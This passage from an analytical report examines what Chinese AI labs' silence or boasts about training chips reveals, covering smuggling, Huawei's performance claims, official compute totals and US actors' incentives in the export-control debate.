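The second step already looks doubtful. A seller with six apples loses nothing by saying so when buyers suspect fewer, but a lab that admits to having even a few smuggled chips gives investigators a confession and a lead to its supplier. The lab may therefore prefer to remain under suspicion.

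### Why the argument fails for chips

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed what happens when disclosure has a cost. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains that investors can then no longer tell whether a silent manager has bad news or has good news that is not worth the cost of releasing. The manager discloses only above some threshold T. At that point, the value of disclosing, after paying the cost c, equals the average value of those who stay silent:

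T − c = E[x | x ≤ T]

Suppose that showing a grade carries a penalty equivalent to 0.3 grade points. The threshold for disclosing is then 2.6. A student with exactly 2.6 gets 2.3 either way, because 2.6 minus the penalty is 2.3 and the silent students, who range from 2.0 to 2.6, also average 2.3. A larger penalty raises the threshold, and when the penalty reaches a full grade point, nobody discloses and silence carries no information.

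A lab whose chips are all lawful also has reasons not to name them. Doing so carries political risks in Washington and Beijing, and can help rivals work out the lab's methods and budget. The harm also depends on what the lab would reveal, whereas Verrecchia assumed a fixed cost of disclosure. Smith describes later models in which an outsider is more likely to harm a firm that reports good news, for instance by entering its market. In one of them, firms disclose only middling results. Chinese labs may face a similar problem, since a huge lawful cluster abroad would impress customers but might also alarm Washington.

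Unravelling also stops when some people have nothing to report. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their firm's future earnings. One answer is that some managers have no news and cannot prove it, so observers cannot distinguish them from managers who are withholding bad news. If a fifth of the students had no grades yet and could not prove it, observers would estimate a silent student's average at about 2.6 instead of 2.0. Every student with an average below 2.6 would then gain by keeping quiet.

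A lab normally knows which chips it used, so this explanation does not strictly apply. But Smith points out that the result is the same if some managers do not care what the market thinks, and many people who publish AI models may be in that position. On Hugging Face, a website that hosts models for download, the standard description page is called a model card. It has a place for the training hardware, but in an optional section on carbon emissions, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. Someone who skips that section may have no interest in export controls, and someone who has adapted another company's model may not know what chips trained the original.

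Outsiders can rarely check a claim about chips, which is the most serious difficulty in drawing inferences from a lab's silence. The buyers in Grossman's model can count apples or weigh a diamond, and they treat a promise the seller will not guarantee as silence. If US officials treat a lab's account of its hardware the same way, an innocent lab gains little by giving one, and more innocent labs will stay silent. Milgrom noted that the buyer must also be able to tell when the seller is holding something back. DeepSeek's V3 report gave readers no way to tell what else the company owned.

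Silence still deserves some weight. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to another. Players revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as the theory predicts. But many recipients were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. People who follow Chinese AI seldom get such feedback, because they seldom learn which chips a lab really used.

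### How common silence is

How much we can infer from a lab's silence depends on how often labs with nothing to hide also stay silent. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a Hugging Face audit published on 4 June 2026, gives a rough idea. It examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on the site as of early May, searching each model card and any linked research paper or code for signs of the training chips. Strong evidence, such as a reference to Nvidia's CUDA software, could be enough by itself. A language model judged cases with weaker evidence.

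There were signs of Nvidia chips for 1,581 of 3,876 models (41%), and no recoverable sign of any maker's chips for more than 40%. Zhipu was the only notable lab whose documents disclosed training on Huawei's Ascend chips.

The method can err in both directions. Code that mentions CUDA may show only that the developer expected users to run the model on Nvidia chips. The search also left out some chipmakers, such as the US company Cerebras, and Ríos and colleagues acknowledge that some information appears only in Chinese-language announcements. The true share of developers that don't disclose their hardware could therefore be lower than 40%. But the share that don't reveal whether they used chips restricted by export controls is probably much higher, because a reference to CUDA looks the same whether the developer used a lawfully bought H800 or a smuggled H100. Hugging Face wants hardware disclosure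 to become the norm, which gives it some interest in finding that disclosure is poor, but it has published the code and data so that others can check the result.

Notable labs other than Zhipu may still have trained on Ascend chips. Ríos and colleagues note that the press has widely reported such training by DeepSeek, although DeepSeek's model cards and technical reports do not disclose it. That silence doesn't show whether the press reports are right. If they are, DeepSeek left out news that would have pleased Beijing, an important audience, which would be a clear failure of unravelling. If they are wrong, DeepSeek had nothing to disclose.

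Leading American labs disclose just as little about their hardware, even though they can lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips. Press reports and company announcements link OpenAI and Anthropic to chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, but neither lab discloses which hardware trained which model. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of closed models, those whose parameters the developer keeps private. Ríos and colleagues say the share of developers who report it themselves must be even lower.

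*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose, and found that training compute was among the topics on which they were most secretive. DeepSeek and Alibaba scored in the middle group with Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta. France's Mistral and two American companies, Midjourney and xAI, scored lower. US companies scored slightly higher than others, but mostly because they published more about matters such as usage policies.

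The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect new questions and newly added companies, but some companies also stopped disclosing information they had previously given. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model but gave no such figure in 2025. A company can therefore stop reporting its compute even if it has no Chinese export-control problem to hide.

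### A worked example

Bayes' theorem shows how much an observation should change a belief. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a Chinese lab holds restricted chips. Suppose also that a lab with such chips would stay silent about its hardware 90% of the time, and a lab without them 40% of the time. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Out of 100 labs like this one, 50 would hold restricted chips and 45 of those would be silent. The other 50 would hold none, and 20 of those would be silent. That makes 65 silent labs, of which 45 hold restricted chips:

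0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 69%

A lab's silence about its hardware raises the probability from 50% to 69%, which is meaningful but far from proof. This estimate depends heavily on how often innocent labs stay silent.

| Chance that a lab without restricted chips is silent | Probability that a silent lab holds them |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 40% | 69% |
| 62% | 59% |
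| 80% | 53% |
| 90% | 50% |

The top row shows the unravelling result, in which every innocent lab names its hardware. In the bottom row, innocent and guilty labs are silent equally often, so silence doesn't change the analyst's estimate. The 40% in the worked example is close to the share of models without a signal in the Hugging Face audit, but that share covers developers of every kind, including any who are hiding something. For a leading lab, 62% may be a better estimate, since Epoch has no hardware information for that share of closed models. Even 62% may be too low if the lab names the chip's maker but not the exact chip. On these assumptions, a leading Chinese lab's silence should move an analyst's estimate of the probability that it is guilty from 50% to between 50% and 60%.

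Two analysts can respond correctly to the same silence and still disagree about the lab, because the conclusion also depends on what each believed beforehand. With the original 90% and 40%, an analyst who began at 10% would end at 20%, and one who began at 80% would end at 90%.

Silence alone also cannot show how a lab got its chips. Suppose the analyst splits the initial 50% equally between smuggled chips in China and restricted chips that the lab lawfully rented abroad before November 2026. If the lab would be silent 90% of the time in either case, each possibility rises from 25% to about 35%, so smuggling is still less likely than not. The calculation also doesn't show how many restricted chips the lab has, since a lab with a hundred and a lab with ten thousand could have equal reason to keep quiet.

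A lab may also have decided once not to discuss hardware for any of its models. If so, five releases that don't name the hardware are worth little more as evidence than one. An analyst who treated them as five independent pieces of evidence would overstate their weight and get 98% in the worked example.

### When silence is stronger evidence

Silence is more informative when a lab used to name its chips and then stopped. Its earlier reports show that it was once able and willing to disclose this, which makes some innocent explanations less likely. An omission from an otherwise detailed document is also more informative than an empty model card, because the developer clearly wrote the rest with care.

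DeepSeek's V4 paper fits both descriptions. It was detailed but did not name the chips used, though the company had done so for earlier models. Judging by the Blackwell traces, a reader who took the omission as a sign of newer chips would have been right, but could not have known whether DeepSeek had broken any rule. One famous case also does not show how often such guesses are right. DeepSeek might have dropped the details for commercial reasons, as AI21 may have done.

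Timing could help separate these explanations. If Chinese labs stopped naming their hardware soon after a US rule made a source of chips illegal, while labs elsewhere disclosed as much as before, export controls would be the more likely cause. If labs everywhere became more secretive at the same rate, commercial motives would be a better explanation. The November 2026 rule on remote access could allow this comparison. Even a clear difference would not show that Chinese labs were breaking the rules, because a lab might stop naming its hardware to protect a foreign data centre that had obtained the necessary licence.

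Suppose that 60% of labs that had begun using restricted chips would stop naming their hardware after such a rule, compared with 15% of other labs. An analyst who saw a 50% chance that a lab had begun using restricted chips would then raise that estimate to 80% if the lab stopped naming its hardware.

Changes in what labs normally disclose would have a similar effect. Ríos and colleagues want developers to make hardware a standard part of every model's documentation. If that became normal and only 10% of innocent labs still left it out, an omission would move an analyst from 50% to 90%, rather than to less than 60% as it does now.

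## When do Chinese companies and officials overstate instead?

A lab that hides restricted chips is mostly worried about Washington, but other Chinese organisations answer to customers, investors or superiors who reward large numbers. Huawei wants buyers to believe that its chips can replace Nvidia's. Provinces compete for data centres, ministries must show progress towards national targets, and some labs gain by announcing that they train on Chinese hardware. Chinese organisations therefore don't share a single interest in looking strong or weak, and even one company may want different audiences to believe different things.

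### Huawei's modesty and its boasts

Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, that the United States "has exaggerated Huawei's achievements" and that the company's individual chips were still a generation behind American ones (*The More Open a Country Is*, 2025). Fifteen months later Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, told journalists that Ascend had probably overtaken Nvidia in China.

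Huawei had reason to seem less formidable to US negotiators when Ren made his remark, though calling its chips inferior may have lost it orders. The interview ran on the front page on 10 June 2025, the second day of US–China trade talks in London that Reuters expected to cover export controls. Bloomberg thought the timing looked deliberate, according to Ni's *任正非谈美国封锁下中国芯片发展,外媒争相解读*. Ren was answering a question about US warnings against using Ascend chips, and Capacity's *Huawei CEO admits its chips lag US hardware* (2025) describes American plans for a severe clampdown on them. The remark could also have backfired, because supporters of the export controls could cite it as proof that the controls worked.

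Ren also argued to Chinese readers that China would never catch up with the United States without basic research. Schneider (2025) found this point the most striking in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*. Huawei spends about $25 billion a year on research and development, a third of it on theoretical work, and such spending is easier to defend while the company is still behind.

The admission did Huawei little harm. Semafor's *Huawei chips 'one generation behind' US, CEO says* (2025) noted a report by The Information that Huawei's chips regularly overheated when Chinese technology companies tested them, so important customers already knew of problems. Ren also said that Huawei could get practical results by joining many chips into clusters. If anything, "a generation behind" understated the gap. The 910C has about 0.77 of the H100's arithmetic speed, and Nvidia had by then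 moved on to the B200, which is more than three times as fast as the 910C. SemiAnalysis had also judged Huawei's chip technology to be one generation behind, according to Sun (2025), so Ren conceded only what outsiders had already said. His remark deserves only slightly more trust than an ordinary company statement.

Xu spoke at Huawei's annual conference in Shanghai, which ifeng's *徐直军：华为昇腾中国份额已超英伟达* (2026) dates to 17 September 2026. The event is aimed at customers, who must spend time and money adapting their software if they switch to Ascend. They are more likely to switch if they think everyone else is switching. According to the transcript in Wallstreetcn's *华为徐直军：昇腾中国市场份额已超英伟达，中国芯片自主化是必然之路*, Xu said that Nvidia's share was hard to measure, but that on the data Huawei could collect, Ascend "should" already be ahead. He gave no percentage or method. The headlines on both Chinese reports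 left out these qualifications, as did ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report.

Xu was almost certainly right about lawful sales. The Chinese business site Huxiu reports that licensed H200 sales to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion data-centre revenue in the quarter to 26 July 2026, or under $890 million. Huawei expected its AI processors to bring in about $12 billion in 2026, an average of $3 billion a quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The brokerage Bernstein has also estimated that Huawei had caught up with Nvidia in China, according to Li's *Huawei matches Nvidia in China's AI chip market*.

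The answer may change if smuggled chips count. ChinaTalk estimates that Huawei's chips in China amounted to about 700,000 H100e at the end of 2025, more than all legally bought foreign chips (460,000) but less than legal and smuggled foreign chips together (912,000). These figures are stocks, while market share normally measures sales over a period, so they do not refute Xu. But they show that "the data Huawei could collect" is an important qualification, because smugglers do not report their sales.

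Xu made a bolder claim at the previous year's conference, predicting that Huawei would "be ahead on all fronts" of Nvidia's 2027 product and that its Atlas 950 SuperCluster would have more computing capacity than xAI's Colossus, according to Zhang (2025). George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said that the announcement was well timed for Beijing's self-reliance campaign and that Huawei might be overstating its technical edge. Semafor's *China tech companies tout AI chip advancements* (2025) cited Bloomberg's view that the "growing public swagger" of Chinese technology companies had fuelled a record rally in their shares. Huawei is not listed, but several smaller chipmakers are.

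A year later, Huawei said it was deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000 Ascend 950 cards. At Huawei's advertised speed, the cluster would provide about 126,000 H100e, less than two thirds of the 200,000 H100s that xAI had in one cluster in early 2025. Unless Huawei builds a much larger version, the comparison with Colossus will turn out to be wrong.

Some of Xu's remarks in 2026 were less flattering. He said that Ascend fell far short of meeting Chinese demand, that supplies of the 950PR, mainly used to run finished models, were not large, and that systems built on the 950DT, the training version, were still in testing. Sellers can use scarcity to suggest popularity, and Xu was also urging suppliers to produce more, so talk of a shortage suited him to some extent. But prices support his claim of a shortage. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that quotes for 950DT cards had risen by 20% to 50%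 in two months, although much of the increase came from more expensive high-bandwidth memory.

### Rated speed and delivered speed

Most claims about a chip's computing power refer to its rated speed, the number of operations per second it could perform if it never had to wait for data. Huawei's chips may fall further short of their rated speed in real work than Nvidia's do.

Sun reports that a Huawei system with 384 910C chips has a peak of 300 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second), or 0.78 petaflops per chip. That is about 79% of an H100's 16-bit speed. A widely repeated figure for delivered performance is lower, at about 60% of an H100 when the chips run finished models. *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (Hart, 2026) gives a range of 60% to 70%.

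The press usually credits the 60% figure to researchers at DeepSeek, but DeepSeek appears not to have published a test behind it. Without knowing the model, numerical precision and software version, nobody can repeat the measurement or say whether it would also hold for training. The figure is better treated as a plausible rumour than as a benchmark. If it did come from DeepSeek, it is somewhat more credible, because the company would have had little to gain in Beijing by criticising Huawei's chip. The figure may also be out of date, since software for Ascend has improved and DeepSeek released new tools for it in 2026.

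ChinaTalk counted about 650,000 910Cs. That is 500,000 H100e at a ratio of 0.77 H100e per chip, or 390,000 at a ratio of 0.6. The difference of 110,000 is about 12% of ChinaTalk's estimate for all Chinese-made chips.

A seller can make a chip look much faster by choosing which test results to quote. In 2024 Wang Tao, an executive at a Huawei innovation centre in Jiangsu, said that the 910B reached 80% of the performance of Nvidia's A100 in some tests of training language models and beat it by 20% in others, according to Silicon UK's *Huawei Claims AI Chip Equals Nvidia*. ChinaTalk's totals imply that the two chips have almost the same rated speed, about 0.33 and 0.32 H100e. Wang gave both results, but a seller who quoted only the second would have hidden the tests in which the 910B was slower.

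Even rated speeds can support conflicting descriptions of the same chip. Analysts cited by Macau Daily Times consider Huawei's Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to Nvidia's H200 by some measures. Somala and Bye (2026), in the Epoch AI article *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the chip at half an H100, which has the same peak arithmetic speed as an H200. The disagreement may come from the numerical precision used for the comparison. By Huawei's specifications, a system of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards delivers one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) at 8-bit precision and two at 4-bit, according to Yang (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. Each card thus performs about 1 petaflop at 8-bit, half the H100's speed, and about 2 petaflops at 4-bit. The H100 and H200 have no faster 4-bit mode, so their peak is their 8-bit speed of 2 petaflops. The Ascend 950 matches them only for work that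 can tolerate 4-bit numbers.

### Provinces competing for data centres

Local governments announce computing capacity much as they announce new factories. A high total suggests that officials are carrying out national policy, and it may attract investors. Provinces also compete with one another for rank. Jiangsu Provincial Government's *Jiangsu's Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026) reports 65.51 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 and second place in a national index.

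Guizhou, a poorer south-western province that specialises in data centres, reported more compute. Its total passed 150 exaflops in 2025, nearly triple the 2024 figure, and AI compute made up over 90% of it, according to China Daily (2026). The province aimed to reach 190 exaflops in 2026. China Daily also reports that 50 data centres "have been built or are under construction", but does not specify whether the 150 exaflops also include unfinished sites, or at what precision officials measured them.

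The best check on such figures is how much the machines are used. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告*, published in November 2025 by CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, says that use of AI computing centres varies widely, most notably at those led by local governments or state investment platforms. Because the ministry promotes such centres, this finding is more credible than praise would be. The National Bureau of Statistics article *从“中国云谷”迈向“世界算谷”* promotes the ambition of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, to become a world computing hub, but it also admits that the city still has to improve the use of its capacity.

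Provinces might also count the same machines twice, for example if a company reports a cluster where it has its headquarters and the host province reports it again. No well-documented case has come to light, but someone with all the provincial figures could test for it. The National Data Administration, the central government's data agency, says that China had 1,590 exaflops of AI compute at the end of 2025 and that 80% of the country's AI compute is in eight hub regions. The hubs should therefore have about 1,270 exaflops. If their own reports added up to much more, the likely cause would be double counting or a difference in numerical precision.

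### The official total of 1,590 exaflops

Ministries have a motive to report rapid growth because they help set national targets and publish the figures that show whether China has met them. The National Data Administration's total came with a boast that China ranked second in the world. Gao's Xinhua report on the agency's annual survey, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (2026), gives the total as 1.59 million petaflops at 16-bit precision. The opening of Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) repeats the number for foreign readers but omits the 16-bit qualifier.

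An H100 has a peak of about 0.989 petaflops at 16-bit and twice that at 8-bit. Dividing the official total by each gives:

1,590,000 / 0.989 ≈ 1.61 million H100e

1,590,000 / 1.979 ≈ 0.80 million H100e

The first result is correct if the agency's label is accurate. The H100e is defined by 8-bit speed, but most AI chips run twice as fast at 8-bit as at 16-bit, so the ratio between two chips is nearly the same at either precision. The second result would be correct if data-centre operators had reported 8-bit speeds, or if they had copied the highest 16-bit speeds from Nvidia's brochures, which assume that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros.

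| Estimate for the end of 2025 | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Official total, read as 16-bit | 1.61 |
| Official total, if really 8-bit | 0.80 |
| ChinaTalk, all chips inside China | 1.82 |
| ChinaTalk, without smuggled chips | 1.36 |

Comparing the official total with ChinaTalk's estimates gives no sign that Beijing exaggerated how much AI compute China had. Taken as labelled, the total is 12% below ChinaTalk's central estimate for chips on Chinese soil. It is 18% above the estimate that excludes smuggled chips, but operators may well have included those chips. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in ChinaTalk's estimates. If the total really used 8-bit speeds, it would be too low.

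The reported growth is harder to believe.

| Date | Published by | Exaflops | What it covers | Precision given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | National Data Administration | 280 | All computing | 32-bit |
| June 2025 | Industry ministry | 788 | AI | None |
| August 2025 | National Data Administration | 780 | AI | None |
| End of 2025 | National Data Administration | 1,590 | AI | 16-bit |
| March 2026 | Industry ministry | 1,882 | AI | None |
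| June 2026 | Industry ministry | 2,185 | AI | None |

The two bodies' figures for summer 2025, in Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025) and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025), are so close that they probably share a method. If so, their figures imply that China's AI compute doubled in the second half of 2025. At 16-bit, the increase of about 800 exaflops equals about 810,000 H100e, or 45% of all the compute ChinaTalk estimated was in China at the end of the year. That pace would quadruple China's compute in a year, faster than the world's 3.3-fold growth, yet Epoch found that Chinese companies' share of the world's compute was falling at the time. Beijing was also discouraging H20 imports for much of that period.

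Growth then slowed. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) and Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) imply an increase of about 600 exaflops in the first half of 2026, even though Chinese chipmakers were expanding production. In late 2025, officials may have started counting existing data centres they had previously missed, or changed the numerical precision at which they measured capacity. Either change would have made reported capacity jump without any new chips.

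The market research company IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker, estimated 725 exaflops for 2024 and forecast 1,037 for 2025, according to Gu (2025). The official figure was 53% higher than their forecast. Inspur sells AI servers and benefits from talk of a boom, so it had no obvious reason to forecast too little. But the two companies may have used a narrower definition, and a forecast is a weaker check on the official figure than a count would be.

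A change of unit can also make a target look easy to beat. A national plan translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called for more than 300 exaflops of computing power by 2025, with AI compute making up 35%, or about 105 exaflops. The figure of 1,590 exaflops is about 15 times that target, but the target appears to be measured at 32-bit precision, which the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) used for total computing power. An H100 performs about 15 times as many operations per second at 16-bit precision as in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so the change of unit could account for the whole overshoot.

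The next target will be easier to check if officials keep to one unit. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that the industry ministry announced in September 2026 that it wants 9,800 exaflops of AI compute by 2030. Reaching that from 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 requires growth of 44% a year. China would miss the target if it kept adding only 600 exaflops every half year, but the required growth rate is far below the recent growth rate of the world's stock.

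### How much of it is idle?

Both the official total and ChinaTalk's estimate include unused chips, so idle capacity can't explain a gap between them. It does affect how much work China gets from its chips.

The industry ministry put the overall utilisation of China's computing facilities at 71.4% in June 2026. Xinhua did not define utilisation in its short report, and it could mean the share of time machines are working or the share of rack space occupied. The figure also covers ordinary computing as well as AI. An average of 71.4% is compatible with CAICT's finding that use varies widely between AI centres.

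In December 2025 the National Data Administration said that its new national system could monitor 857,000 petaflops of computing power but schedule only 96,000, according to Gao (2025), in *我国建成高质量数据集超10万个,规模超890PB*. The 96,000 petaflops are better understood as the part that the system can assign to users than as evidence that China uses only 11% of its compute. A company's private cluster may be busy all day even if the system can't assign it to users. The figure for monitored compute is more revealing, because it equals only 54% of the total that the same agency published for the end of the year. Unless the two figures use different precisions, the agency must have relied on other sources, such as reports from operators, for much of the rest.

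Underused centres can exist alongside a shortage of compute. Dong Longfei, an executive at the chipmaker Moore Threads, told Yang in July 2026 that demand for compute exceeded supply. Dong was speaking to a newspaper for investors and had an incentive to say so, but the rising price of Ascend cards supports his claim. CAICT's report suggests why spare capacity does not relieve the shortage. Training a large model requires a cluster of some 10,000 advanced chips, while a centre a tenth of that size or smaller can only train small models or run finished ones. A lab cannot easily combine underused centres in several provinces into one large cluster. The industry ministry seems to recognise the problem. In August 2025 its vice minister, Xiong Jijun, called for more orderly construction and more efficient use, which an official interested only in higher totals would have had no reason to do.

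### Labs that say they trained on Chinese chips

A lab that announces training on domestic chips pleases Beijing and helps Huawei win other customers. The clearest example is Zhipu's claim to have trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips. Nothing suggests that it is false, but it covers only that model, not the company's others. A lab could also truthfully say it "trained" a model on Huawei's Ascend chips if it used them only for a short final stage, after months of pre-training on Nvidia hardware.

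If a lab that claims to have used only Chinese hardware publishes its model's parameters, outsiders can check the claim with the method that Unemployment Labs used on DeepSeek's V4. Traces of an Nvidia chip would cast serious doubt on the claim. Finding no traces would prove little, because later training can erase them.

Other people sometimes make the claim on a lab's behalf. Hart wrote in September 2026 that V4 had shown frontier performance was possible without US chips. DeepSeek did not say that in its V4 paper, and two months later Unemployment Labs found the Blackwell traces.

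Huawei's timetable is another check on overstated claims. Xu said in September 2026 that large-scale supply of training systems based on the 950DT would begin around the end of the year, and that he expected many models to be trained on them from 2027. A lab that claimed to have trained a large model on such systems before then would have to explain how it got them. The timetable is also a check on DeepSeek's reported plan to install 160,000 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Hart took the plan as confirmation that China's build-out had moved from planning to execution, but less than two weeks later Xu said that the systems were still in testing. At half an H100 each, the chips would add about 80,000 H100e, but a count of China's stock should exclude them until Huawei delivers them.

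## Who in the United States gains from a high figure, and who from a low one?

In American arguments about export controls, high figures for Huawei and low figures for smuggling help opponents of the controls, and the reverse helps supporters. Neither side gains from both figures being high or both being low, so knowing whether a speaker wants China to look strong or weak is not enough to identify the speaker's incentives.

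Some of these interests are documented in public records, such as a company's sales reports or an agency's request for a larger budget. Others are inferred from what a party in that position would likely gain.

### Interests by component

| Component | Figure that helps opponents of controls | Figure that helps supporters of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic production, mainly Huawei's | High: China can manage without US chips, so a ban only costs American companies sales | Low: the controls are working, and US chips would fill a real gap |
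| Smuggled chips | Low: existing safeguards are good enough | High: enforcement needs more money and stricter rules |
| Remote access | Low: renting is too small to need a licence | High: renting is a large loophole |
| Legal purchases | Low: permitted sales are too small to threaten security | High: American companies are equipping a rival |

The entries for domestic production and smuggling match arguments both sides have made in public, but those for remote access and legal purchases are mostly inferred.

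The table assumes that each side makes its usual argument, but people can also use the same figures to argue the opposite. An opponent of export controls could cite a high smuggling figure as proof that controls are futile. A supporter could cite a high figure for Huawei to argue for tighter limits on chipmaking equipment. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June 2026 that controls on this equipment were crucial to America's lead, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). An official who wants tighter equipment limits has less reason to play down Huawei than one who is defending a ban on chip sales.

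Opposite biases can also cancel out in a total. Suppose two advocates start from ChinaTalk's estimates for the end of 2025. For domestic production and smuggling, each picks whichever end of each 90% range suits their case, and both leave legal purchases and remote access at the central estimates.

| H100e | Domestic production | Smuggled | Legal purchases and remote access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
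| ChinaTalk's central estimates | 904,000 | 452,000 | 1,486,000 | 2.84 million |
| Opponent of controls | 1,100,000 | 193,500 | 1,486,000 | 2.78 million |
| Supporter of controls | 560,000 | 1,345,000 | 1,486,000 | 3.39 million |

The opponent puts domestic production 22% above the central estimate and smuggling 57% below it, but the total still rounds to 2.8 million H100e, the same as ChinaTalk's. A reader who checked only the total would miss both differences. The supporter's total is 19% above ChinaTalk's, even though supporters usually describe Chinese computing as weak.

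### Nvidia and "all the chips they need"

Nvidia's financial interest is well documented. On an earnings call in 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, complained that China's $50 billion AI market was "effectively closed to U.S. industry". He has said that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls. The brokerage Bernstein put Nvidia's share at about 40% in 2025 and predicted 8% for 2026, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026).

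A strong Huawei helps Nvidia argue that the controls have failed, and Huang has often described Huawei and China as strong. In spring 2025 he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Huawei was rapidly expanding its efforts to build AI data centres in other countries. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China would win the AI race, then revised this to say it was "nanoseconds behind". Pottinger (2026) quoted both remarks to Congress in *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party* to rebut them.

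Huang went further in May 2026, after travelling to Beijing with President Trump. "China obviously has all the chips they need", he said in an interview reported in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'* (2026), adding that this was why China did not need Nvidia's. In the same interview, he argued that American companies should compete and win around the world, because foreign sales bring in revenue, tax and jobs, and lead other countries to build on American technology.

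The remark is in tension with the case for selling to China. If Chinese buyers didn't need Nvidia's chips, there would be little revenue to win and little chance of making them depend on American technology. The remark and the case for sales are compatible if Chinese companies have enough chips to get by but would still buy Nvidia's if both governments let them. Huang may also have meant something narrower, because he went on to say he thought China had more than enough technology for its "national security reasons". China's armed forces could have all the chips they need while its commercial labs are short of them.

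The remark was wrong as a description of the whole Chinese industry. Rui Ma, founder of the research firm Tech Buzz China, told the Associated Press a month later that demand for AI chips in China still exceeded supply. Huawei's Eric Xu said much the same in September. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Tencent and Alibaba warned in November of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans. That warning is weaker evidence about conditions in May, because Washington had tightened its rules in the meantime.

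At the time of the interview, Nvidia's forecast to investors included no sales from China. Companies can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so the forecast deserves more trust than a television interview. It supports Huang's claim that China was not going to buy, but not his explanation, because Beijing's import restrictions would also have prevented sales.

### The "tall tales" exchange

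The sharpest public dispute over smuggling began in April 2025, between Nvidia and Anthropic, the American lab that makes the Claude models. That January, the Biden administration had published the Diffusion Framework, a rule that sorted countries into three tiers with different limits on AI chips. It was due to take effect on 15 May. Anthropic wanted the government to keep the rule and strengthen it, while Nvidia wanted significant changes.

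In *Securing America's compute advantage* (30 April 2025), Anthropic described "sophisticated smuggling operations" and documented cases worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It said smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed GPUs with live lobsters, and that Chinese firms were rapidly setting up shell companies in third countries. Anthropic asked for more money for BIS. It also wanted to lower the limit on what buyers in the middle tier of countries could purchase without a licence, then the equivalent of 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million.

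Nvidia replied that American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in baby bumps or with lobsters. It also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win in AI. Anthropic responded that national security was "bigger than the interest of any single company" and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented. Nolan (2025) noted in *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* that the controls Anthropic wanted could reduce Nvidia's revenue.

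Nvidia had mocked the weakest part of Anthropic's argument, its smuggling anecdotes. The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025) traced them to a 2022 story on the technology site Wccftech. Wccftech itself said, in *NVIDIA's chips have been smuggled to China through live lobsters*, that the unusual incidents it had covered mostly involved consumer PC hardware. They were therefore poor evidence about the servers that train AI models, but mocking them did not answer Anthropic's claim about shell companies.

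Later criminal cases supported that claim. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, announced in March 2026, the defendants sent at least $510 million in servers to China between late April and mid-May 2025, while Anthropic and Nvidia were arguing. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* describes another scheme active at the time.

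| Case | Conduct | Value | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | Diverted through a Southeast Asian company | At least $510 million in a few weeks | One guilty plea, one not guilty plea, one defendant not yet in court |
| Hao Global, Texas | Exported H100s and H200s, or tried to, from October 2024 to May 2025 | At least $160 million | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Earthmade Computer, California | Shipped servers through Kuala Lumpur | About $300 million | Owner charged in October 2026 |
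| Janford Realtor, Florida | Exported 400 A100s through Malaysia and Thailand | $3.89 million in payments from China | Four people charged in November 2025 |

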